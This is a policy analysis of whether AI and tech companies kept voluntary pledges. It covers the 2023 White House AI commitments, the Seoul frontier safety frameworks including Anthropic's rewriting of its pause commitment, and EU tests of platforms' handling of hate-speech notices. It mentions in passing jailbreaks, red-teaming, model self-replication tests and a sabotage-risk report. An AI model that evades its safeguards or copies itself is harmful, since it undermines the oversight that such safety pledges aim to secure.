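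Other points required some action, but not much. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government agency had set up. Meta got the point for protecting children through its partnerships with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The researchers note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they chose to credit helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against those steps.

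### Whether a low score shows a broken promise

To conclude from a zero that a company broke its promise, one has to make several assumptions, and some hold much better than others.

Wang and colleagues also assume that each promise covered the product they judged. They judged Microsoft by Phi-4, a deliberately small model. Microsoft signed the July version of the commitments, so it could argue that the promises about particular models didn't apply to Phi-4 because it was not more powerful overall than GPT-4. Scale AI got no point for internal red-teaming because it had described none for Donovan, its product for military and intelligence planning. Yet much of Scale AI's business is testing other developers' models, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it red-teams those.

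An indicator also has to match the promise it scores, and the one for reporting safety evaluations, like the one for bug bounties, may not. Microsoft published safety results for Phi-4 but got no point because they did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The pledge asks companies to report the evaluations they "conducted", so if Microsoft ran none on these weapons, it had no such results to report, though it may have neglected its red-teaming promise.

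Some criteria follow the pledge's wording closely and still produce odd results. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. OpenAI got no point for helping citizens understand AI, because the fund's description covered the technology's capabilities but not its "nature, limitations, and impact". The pledge lists all four, so the judgement is defensible, but few people would call this a broken promise.

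The most doubtful assumption is that a company that kept a promise would have published evidence of it. This holds for the public reporting commitment, because the companies promised to publish. OpenAI's usage policies listed prohibited uses, for example, but the researchers found no description of appropriate uses for its models. If they searched well enough, OpenAI broke that part of the pledge. The assumption is also fairly safe for public bug bounties, which only work if people know about them. It is weak for model weight security, and for information that companies share privately with governments and may not be free to disclose.

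The red-teaming commitment includes a promise to publish, although the researchers write that only the public reporting commitment does. Under the red-teaming commitment, companies also agreed to disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures" in their reports on new models. A company that tested its model thoroughly but published nothing about how it did so would therefore have broken part of that commitment.

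Finally, the researchers have to find the evidence and judge it consistently. They reviewed hundreds of documents but warn that companies often remove pages or bury them deep in their websites. Some of the judgements also look uneven. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI got the point for external red-teaming because they had taken part in the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. IBM had hired an outside company to red-team its models and Salesforce had run two external exercises, but neither got the point because they had published too few details. Google did not get the point for covering every listed danger because it had not tested the effects of tool use. Anthropic did, although the reason given for its score does not mention tool use.

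Wang and colleagues justify using public evidence by pointing out that the commitments were public and prominent, and that the companies had themselves spoken in favour of transparency. They also argue that most companies could reveal more without harming their finances, reputation or security. At least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, which suggests that the others could have published something too. The pledge also aimed to earn public trust, and precautions can earn trust only if the public knows about them.

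This is a good argument for marking companies down for silence. Anthropic revealed little to potential thieves by indicating that it had an insider-risk programme, and other companies could have done the same. But the argument supports criticising companies for poor disclosure, not for breaking promises. Giving points for disclosure also makes them easy to earn, since writing a sentence about a programme takes far less work than running one. A zero is fairly strong evidence of a broken promise on public reporting, but hardly any evidence of one on model weights.

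### What journalists found in 2024

Journalists had an advantage over the researchers because they could question the companies and use outside sources. MIT Technology Review wrote to the seven original signatories on the pledge's first anniversary, and all except Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the results as showing progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting.

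This broadly matches the later scores, but the two checks aren't fully independent because both relied heavily on the companies' own accounts. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI* quotes Merve Hickok, an expert on AI and democracy at the university, who saw "some good practices" in how companies treated their own products but thought they were "nowhere near" where they needed to be on governance and protecting rights.

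Transformer relied on independent critics for another anniversary check, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, and asked the companies about some of their findings. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies' safety work for the website AI Lab Watch, said most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. The bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important problems such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). He thought even such a limited programme "arguably complies with the commitment" because the wording was so vague.

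Stein-Perlman also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger named in the pledge. Meta replied that it didn't test for this specifically but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a first step towards it. Meta's silence alone could not have confirmed the missing test, and the reply supports the zero that Wang and colleagues later gave the company on whether it covered all the listed dangers.

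The two checks conflict on OpenAI's bug bounty. Transformer reported that it excluded problems with the company's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for bug bounties, one of them for expanding the programme to include "model issues". They cite an OpenAI document from 2023, so one of the two checks is mistaken unless the company later narrowed the programme.

Press reports also contained evidence about how carefully companies tested their models. OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week, according to a Washington Post article that Transformer cites. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." The researchers nevertheless gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, based largely on its published report on o1, a later model. The testing of o1 may have been much better, but a newspaper report that it was just as rushed would not have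 changed the score, because the researchers did not count press reports.

Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that the companies had "the trappings" of responsible AI development "without a lot of the follow-through". He added that outsiders didn't know what the companies tested for or what they found. That second claim is probably too sweeping for OpenAI and Anthropic, which published red-teaming results for their flagship models. It is more accurate for Google, Amazon and Meta, which described their methods but not the results, according to Wang and colleagues.

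### Proposed remedies and company responses

Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state exactly what each company has to achieve and what evidence would be enough to show it. That detail would have settled whether a company needed one bug bounty or two. They also want commitments to fit each company's role. They cite a 2024 White House pledge against sexual abuse images, which set different duties for Meta and Microsoft because they run different kinds of platform. With tailored commitments, researchers would not have had to decide how to score Palantir on the security of models it didn't develop.

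The researchers also recommend that pledges let the public verify compliance. Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did for each commitment. The researchers hope such reports would also clarify which actions companies took only because of the pledge. That is optimistic, since a company can only guess at what it would have done otherwise and has a stake in the answer.

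Regular reports would make a company's silence easier to interpret, but someone would still have to check them, because companies would be reporting on themselves. Eight signatories had already published some account of how they were meeting the commitments, and the researchers disagreed with parts of these accounts. Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, though it had already promised to publish such information under another commitment. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Under the 2026 White House accord, outside auditors are meant to check companies' reports.

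The companies have mostly responded by repeating that they are keeping their promises. In late 2024 the original signatories told the news service MLex that they were testing models inside and outside the company before release, sharing what they had learned about risks and designing watermarks. Meanwhile, former employees and board members were warning lawmakers that heavy investment and soaring valuations could undermine those promises.

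No one appears to have rescored all 16 companies on the same indicators since then, so the published scores are two years old and cover models that most of the companies have long since replaced.

Wang and colleagues singled out Anthropic for praise because it had a web page that matched each of its commitments to its actions. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported that Anthropic had removed its 2023 commitments from its website. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Even if it did honour them, outsiders had lost a convenient way to check.

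Anthropic has a page, last updated in July 2026, about how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. The page groups the company's work by subject because the pledges overlap, which makes it harder to match an action to a particular promise. It begins with risk assessment and the company's safety framework, which Anthropic first published in September 2023, two months after signing the White House pledge.

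## Promises to write and follow one's own safety rules, as AI companies made in Seoul

Under the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised to look for dangers in new models but did not promise to hold a model back if they found any. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, addressed that gap. Each company promised to write its own rule for when a model is too dangerous to build or release, publish the rule and follow it.

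An outsider can check whether a company has written its safety rules, whether they contain what it promised, whether it follows them, and whether it keeps them unchanged once they become burdensome to follow. Each check depends more than the last on what the company chooses to disclose.

### What the companies promised

According to the text the UK government published, each of the 16 original signatories promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. They would assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and take advice from trusted outsiders such as its home government.

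In the text's strongest promise, in its fourth paragraph, each company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to help an untrained person make a nerve agent, and its tests show that a new model could. The company then has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and abandon the model if they cannot make the remaining risk acceptable.

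Each company chooses the threshold, designs the tests and judges the results. A note to the text states that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but doesn't specify who should be able to do so. Companies also promised to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing whether they follow their frameworks, so a company that involves no outsiders could keep this promise by saying so. Companies may withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details from the public, but should still share them with trusted parties.

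Two other clauses affect what counts as compliance. The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, so a company with less capable models could argue that it has little to assess. The signatories' approaches also "may evolve in the future", as long as the companies publish the changes and their reasons.

### Who has published a framework

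By the deadline, six of the 16 companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by ITU (2025), the United Nations telecommunications agency. These figures come from the Seoul Commitment Tracker, a website where Tyler Johnston's watchdog group, The Midas Project (2025), grades each company. The group gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. Meta, xAI and Mistral were among the ten companies it judged had not fully met the commitments.

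METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025 and again that December. By then four more companies had signed (Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax), bringing the total to 20. Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, so the other ten came from the original 16 signatories, which matches the tracker's six full and four partial successes. Companies that meant to publish seem to have done so by the deadline or within weeks of it, and its passing put little visible pressure on the rest.

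METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It treats two more as special cases. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance rules without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is stricter, counting eight of the 20 signatories as having failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese ones.

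At least two signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had still not published a safety framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. Z.ai's chief executive had meanwhile signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

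Mistral objects to the way the institute grades it. The company told Axios that anyone can download its models, so its customers decide how to deploy them and can add the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Its chief executive has also called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". These views may explain why Mistral doesn't want a framework, but it was already releasing downloadable models when it signed the promise to publish one.

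This is the only part of the Seoul pledge that, like the carmakers' promise, requires a specific result by a specific date, which anyone can check. Mistral and Z.ai have plainly broken it. IBM and Samsung have a better defence, because each published something and neither is known for frontier models.

### What the frameworks contain

A company may publish a safety framework that leaves out what it promised to include. In December 2025, METR compared the twelve frameworks and recorded which common elements each one had. Three of these elements closely match the Seoul text: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting a release, and conditions for halting development.

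| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
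| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Only six of the 12 companies, and so six of the 20 signatories, had all three. The tracker had also listed six companies as fully compliant in February, but not the same six, because it listed Meta as falling short. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs rather than catastrophes.

A "yes" in the table means only that the element is present, even if the company qualified it. In its February 2025 framework, Google warned that it might not adopt the protocols unless others in the field adopted similar ones, because some precautions do little good if only one company takes them. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable". The Seoul text does not make a company's promise depend on what its competitors do or on what it can afford.

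The thresholds are also hard for an outsider to apply. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's equivalent threshold was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Two careful testers could disagree about whether the same results met either threshold.

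Companies that put numbers on the harm they want to prevent chose very different ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figures are more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind gives no figure. Even with a precise number, someone still has to estimate how likely a model is to cause that much harm to decide whether it has crossed the threshold.

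*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in established industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A company that adopted the best practice of every one of its peers would still have scored only just over half marks. Low marks don't amount to a broken promise, since the companies didn't promise in Seoul to meet the standards of those industries. But the study also found many commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. This matters under the pledge's own terms, because outsiders need to be able to interpret a threshold to assess whether a company has breached it.

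### The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index covers more than frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains.

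Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They used fixed standards rather than ranking the companies against each other, but each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall score on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

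| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- (0.87) | D- |
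| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | No | No | D | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

The index's main table gives OpenAI a C, but one passage gives it a C+. The C is probably right, because OpenAI's score is just below 2.3, the value of a C+.

The leading companies have improved over a longer period. In the first edition, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, including a failing grade for Meta, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that reproduces a magazine article. But since winter 2025, four companies' grades have fallen and only Meta's has risen.

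Some of that fall may come from changes in the test. The institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, and a new expert joined the panel. For the first time, xAI also did not return the survey. It got an F for current harms, the category that includes the new indicators, after reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. xAI's framework had changed little, if at all. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had credited xAI with numerical thresholds but noted that the company did not specify what would happen if one was crossed. In 2026 the reviewers made the same complaint and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

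The index is a poor measure of whether a company kept its Seoul pledge. Z.ai broke its promise to publish a framework and Alibaba never made such a promise, yet both got a D- for safety frameworks. Reviewers gave both companies some credit for having safety teams. Both had also signed a Chinese industry commitment, which one reviewer dismissed as generic. Compliance with the Seoul commitments is a separate indicator, one of ten in the domain on information sharing, so ignoring the commitments has little effect on a company's grade.

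Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A strict panel would lower every company's grade but would be less likely to change their ranking. The larger weakness, which the institute acknowledges, is that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true.

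### Whether companies follow their frameworks

That weakness is most serious in judging whether a company does what its framework requires. Two years after Seoul, the index lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as "substantially implemented" and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still being implemented. Anthropic's status comes from its own answer to the survey. The reviewers found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests.

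The most detailed public account of a company breaking its own rules comes from the company itself. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the name of its safety framework, and listed several cases in which it had not met "the full letter" of the requirements:

- It finished one round of tests three days later than the three-month interval allowed.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of how well its models work on their own, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first.
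- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. The three-day delay was trivial, and the company said the extra time had improved the tests. The weak techniques are more worrying, because a test that doesn't draw out what a model can do may fail to detect that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic thought this risk was low, but outsiders could not confirm that.

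The company then changed some of the rules it had broken. It rewrote the ambiguous passages and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The longer interval was sensible if the old one had been a mistake, but it also meant that testing three days or three weeks after the old deadline would no longer count as a breach.

These lapses are public only because Anthropic looked for and reported them. Anthropic has since set up channels for employees to report suspected breaches of the policy, and expanded them in early 2026.

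Outsiders can more easily notice when a company releases a model before the documents that should come with it. In early 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 without publishing safety information at first, explaining that the release was experimental. The Seoul signatories had promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, but the text sets no deadline. Google could therefore publish late without clearly breaking the promise, even though a report is most useful before people start using the model.

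Meta's case is similar. In its newest framework, dated 7 April 2026, Meta promises to publish a description of how it intends each of its most advanced models to behave, followed by test results showing how well the model matches it. In June the institute found no such description for Muse Spark, the Meta model it graded. Meta may still publish one, but until it does, nobody outside the company can compare the model's behaviour with what Meta intended.

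A company can also use a model internally for months before the public sees it. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before "deploying" a model, but they didn't specify whether that includes letting thousands of employees use it. OpenAI was the only company to disclose anything about this timing, so the others may do the same or worse.

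### How Anthropic rewrote its rule

Anthropic adopted its policy before any government asked for one, and other companies used it as a model. The policy centred on if-then rules that required Anthropic to put stricter safeguards in place if a model's capabilities crossed a threshold. According to the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever the company's progress outran its safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, likewise describes the original policy as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

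Anthropic made a small, early revision to its safety rules on 14 May 2025, before it first applied its third level of safeguards later that month. These safeguards are meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and to stop thieves from stealing the model. The revision, which Anthropic called minor, changed a footnote about which thieves on the company's own staff the safeguards did not have to stop. Until then, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

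After the change, Anthropic could report that it met the standard without showing that it could stop its most skilled engineers from stealing a model. No employee is known to have stolen one as a result, and a company may never be able to guard fully against such engineers. Anyone who checked only whether Anthropic complied with its current policy would have missed the change.

In the much larger revision, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause and divided the policy in two. One part sets out what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the other sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards for the most dangerous future models are mostly in the second part, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix of commitments that relate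 to competitors.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change at length, and its main reasons were these:

1. The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and by the time they ended the company had more powerful models.
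2. Governments had been slow to act. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act too, but politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
3. One company might be unable to meet the higher levels by itself. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

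Anthropic added that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's spirit. It also gave "heightened competition" as a reason in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

In place of the pause, the company promised more disclosure. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress on them. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances. As of February 2026, none of its models had triggered the outside review. By early April it had reported achieving two of its goals. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security, which is a promise of effort, and the other was to complete an internal report.

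Anthropic's later revisions were mixed. On 2 April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but it already had that freedom and did not promise to use it. On 29 April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of its board, the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. This strengthens the policy because the company no longer has the final say over who reviews it. In May it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger it had in mind. A later copy of METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists a version 3.4.

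The institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided earlier promises to pause. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves less carefully, and OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisers. Meta's earlier framework promised that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. The reviewers thought the framework that replaced it in April 2026 was weaker on pausing, though more detailed in other ways. METR's finding that eight frameworks had conditions for halting development predates these changes at Anthropic and Meta, so that count may now be too high.

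### Whether rewriting a rule breaks the pledge

Anthropic can reasonably argue that it kept its promise. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approaches if they publish the changes and their reasons, and few companies have done this as thoroughly. Anthropic keeps a dated log of every version and, for most revisions, publishes a marked-up copy showing what changed. It had also always said it would revise the policy. Nobody has shown that it trained or released a model in violation of the rules in force at the time.

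There is also a practical argument for revision. The first policy was written when language models could do little more than chat, and it left the higher levels of safeguards largely undefined. Holding a company to a rule it wrote with so little knowledge could make people less safe, for example by forcing it to rush tests to meet a deadline. If a careful company pauses alone while its competitors continue, the most advanced models may come from less careful companies. On this view, revising a rule honestly is better than quietly breaking it or interpreting it so loosely that it has no effect.

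Critics reply that a promise to stop is useful only if a company keeps it when stopping would put it at a disadvantage, and that a company that intends to pause only if its competitors do doesn't need to promise anything in advance. Anthropic's policy had given it a reputation for caution since 2023, but the company dropped the policy's central promise before keeping it required any sacrifice. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

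The timing also counts against Anthropic, though not decisively, because the company was rewriting its rules just as they were starting to bind. Anthropic presents the change as one it made before reaching the higher levels. But two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised. Crossing the threshold would have required a written safety case, not an automatic pause.

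The wording of the Seoul commitments doesn't settle whether a company may change its promise not to develop or deploy a model if it can't reduce the risks enough. The commitments allow companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to evolve, and the promise is in paragraph IV. On a literal reading, a company may therefore change even that promise if it explains why, and only the broad aims stay fixed, such as managing risks effectively. On a narrower reading, companies may change how they measure and reduce risk, but they must still keep the promise. The narrower reading fits the purpose of the commitments better, because under the literal one no company could ever break the promise as long as it published an explanation first.

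The brokers of the Seoul commitments let each AI company set its own target, so there is no outside figure to hold a company to. General Motors, by contrast, had promised its brokers 95 percent. If it had announced in 2022 that supply problems and competition made that unrealistic, lowered its target to 75 percent and met it, few people would have said it had kept its pledge, even if its explanation was honest and correct. For an AI company, the closest equivalent to the 95 percent is the version of its framework in force when it signed, or the first version it published afterwards.

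By that standard, Anthropic has kept its promises to publish a framework and to explain changes to it. It has not kept its 2023 policy's promise to pause, because it withdrew that promise. Whether it has also broken the Seoul pledge depends on whether it would stop if it could not bring a model's risks below its thresholds, and no such case has publicly arisen. Since rewriting its policy, Anthropic no longer promises to stop regardless of what its competitors do, which is hard to reconcile with the narrower reading of paragraph IV. The same doubt applies to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which have weakened their own promises to stop or made them conditional, with less public explanation than Anthropic gave.

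Leading companies now talk about pausing as something to do together. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each statement applies only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None of the companies has defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended. A joint pause may be a more realistic way to stop a dangerous race than asking one company to drop out, but it differs from the Seoul promise, which made each company responsible for its own models.

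## Testing conduct directly, as with the European code on online hate speech

Trackers can test some pledges directly instead of relying on what a company publishes. If a platform has promised to deal with complaints quickly, they can send it complaints and time the response. This is verification in the strict sense, because the trackers, not the company, choose the complaints and record the results. Such tests were the main check on the European code of conduct on illegal hate speech.

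The European Commission, the EU's executive, presented the *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2016) with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter (now X) and YouTube on 31 May 2016. In the code, the companies promised to review most valid notices of illegal hate speech (requests to take down a particular post) in less than 24 hours, and to "remove or disable access to such content, if necessary". Illegal hate speech means public incitement to violence or hatred, as defined in national criminal laws that implement a 2008 EU decision.

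### One round of tests

The seventh round, the last under the original code, ran from 28 March to 13 May 2022. The European Commission's *7th evaluation of the Code of Conduct* (2022) lists 33 civil-society organisations and three public bodies that took part, including Amnesty International Italia and the Spanish interior ministry. They sent 3,634 notices about posts they considered illegal: 1,558 to Facebook, 1,097 to Twitter, 423 to YouTube, 398 to Instagram, 151 to TikTok and seven to the French site Jeuxvideo.com.

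The testers usually reported a post first as ordinary users. If the platform did nothing, organisations with "trusted flagger" status often reported the post again through the direct channel that this status gives them. The testers sent 2,765 notices through the ordinary channels and 869 through the trusted ones. For each notice, they recorded how long the platform took to assess it, whether the post was removed and whether the platform told them its decision. The Commission then published the results.

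The platforms reviewed 64.4 percent of the notices within 24 hours and removed 63.6 percent of the reported posts. The removal rate was 25.4 percentage points higher for notices sent through trusted channels, so the overall rate overstates what an ordinary user could expect.

The method's main weakness is that testers can't see when a moderator reviews a notice, only when a post is removed or a reply arrives. YouTube replied to only 13.5 percent of the notices, but it removed 90.4 percent of the posts and must have reviewed those, so the Commission's figure of 83.3 percent reviewed within a day is possible. But from the second round on, the Commission's timings add up to 100 percent, with no category for notices that got no visible response. If the Commission left those notices out, its scores are too high.

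### Results from 2016 to 2022

The Commission published a factsheet after each of the seven rounds. All the figures below are percentages except the number of notices, and the platform columns show the share of notices each platform reviewed within 24 hours.

| Test period | Notices | All platforms, reviewed within 24 hours | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter | All platforms, posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
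| Oct–Nov 2016 | 600 | 40 | 50 | 60.8 | 23.5 | 28.2 |
| Mar–May 2017 | 2,575 | 51.4 | 57.9 | 42.6 | 39 | 59.1 |
| Nov–Dec 2017 | 2,982 | 81.7 | 89.3 | 62.7 | 80.2 | 70 |
| Nov–Dec 2018 | 4,392 | 88.9 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 88.3 | 71.7 |
| Nov–Dec 2019 | 4,364 | 90.4 | 95.7 | 81.5 | 76.6 | 71 |
| Mar–Apr 2021 | 4,543 | 81 | 81.5 | 88.8 | 81.8 | 62.5 |
| Mar–May 2022 | 3,634 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 54.3 | 63.6 |

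The first removal figure is slightly too low because 44 of the 600 notices went to platforms that hadn't signed the code. Without those notices, the figure would be about 30 percent.

The platforms failed the first test. Věra Jourová, the EU's justice commissioner, said they would "need to do more to make it a success", according to the civil-liberties group Liberties. In the second round the platforms just passed on average, but the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2017) shows that YouTube and Twitter each still reviewed fewer than half of their notices in time. Every company met the target in the third round, according to the Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2018). None of the scored companies fell below it again before the original tests ended.

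The companies were still keeping the letter of the pledge in 2022, even though their average had fallen by 26 points in two rounds, because the pledge required only a majority. That is a low bar for a company that has already reached 90 percent. The European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022) called the fall a "slowdown in progress", which understates it.

The samples were not representative, and they changed from round to round. In 2019 a single Lithuanian gay-rights group sent 1,002 of the 4,364 notices, according to the European Commission's *5th evaluation of the Code of Conduct* (2020). Small changes in the averages therefore mean little, but the later decline is too large to dismiss. A change in the mix of platforms can't explain it, because Facebook, Twitter and Instagram all became much slower between 2019 and 2022. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter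 can't explain it either, because it came months after the last test.

### Whether testing changed the platforms' conduct

The early improvement is consistent with the tests having worked. The companies hired more reviewers and improved their reporting systems between the first round and the third. But the Commission had no comparison group of untested platforms and no figures from before the pledge, since the first round began four months after the companies signed. The companies were also under pressure from Germany. Its justice ministry had obtained similar promises from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube and funded its own tests, and in 2017 the country passed a law that threatened large platforms with fines over their handling of hate speech complaints.

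The companies also had some warning of the tests. The Commission didn't give them the exact dates but told them the approximate period, a practice an official defended as transparency. Testers interviewed for *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) thought the companies could also spot a test from the unusual pattern of reports. One said that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" in the relevant departments during a test. In surveys in 2019 and 2022, the testing organisations rated how well the official results represented the platforms' normal conduct, giving an average of about 2.7 out of 5. A Commission official conceded that the companies probably knew when a test was under way but disputed that this affected how they handled hate speech.

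Some of the same organisations tested the platforms again without warning, to see whether they behaved differently outside the official rounds. In 2021 five of them began five days after the official round ended and sent 658 notices. Feijoo and Berecz (2021), in *First Shadow Monitoring Report 2021*, compared the results with the official ones from the same five countries. The share of notices assessed within 24 hours was almost 13 percentage points lower, while the removal rate was 60.5 percent, down only slightly from 62.8 percent. This fits the suspicion that platforms hurried during official tests. But the platforms also replied to a smaller share of notices, by almost 20 points, and testers rely partly on replies to know that a review has happened. Platforms may therefore have assessed some notices within 24 hours without the testers knowing.

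The results of the 2022 repeat were less clear. Schoorl and Feijoo (2022), in *Final Shadow Monitoring Report 2022*, found that YouTube's removal rate fell from 92 percent in the official round to 37 percent, but Facebook's didn't change and TikTok's rose. Instagram reviewed notices faster than in the official round. The exercise covered only 269 notices across five platforms. Its timings can also be unreliable, since it recorded no indication that YouTube had assessed any notice, even though YouTube had removed more than a third of the posts.

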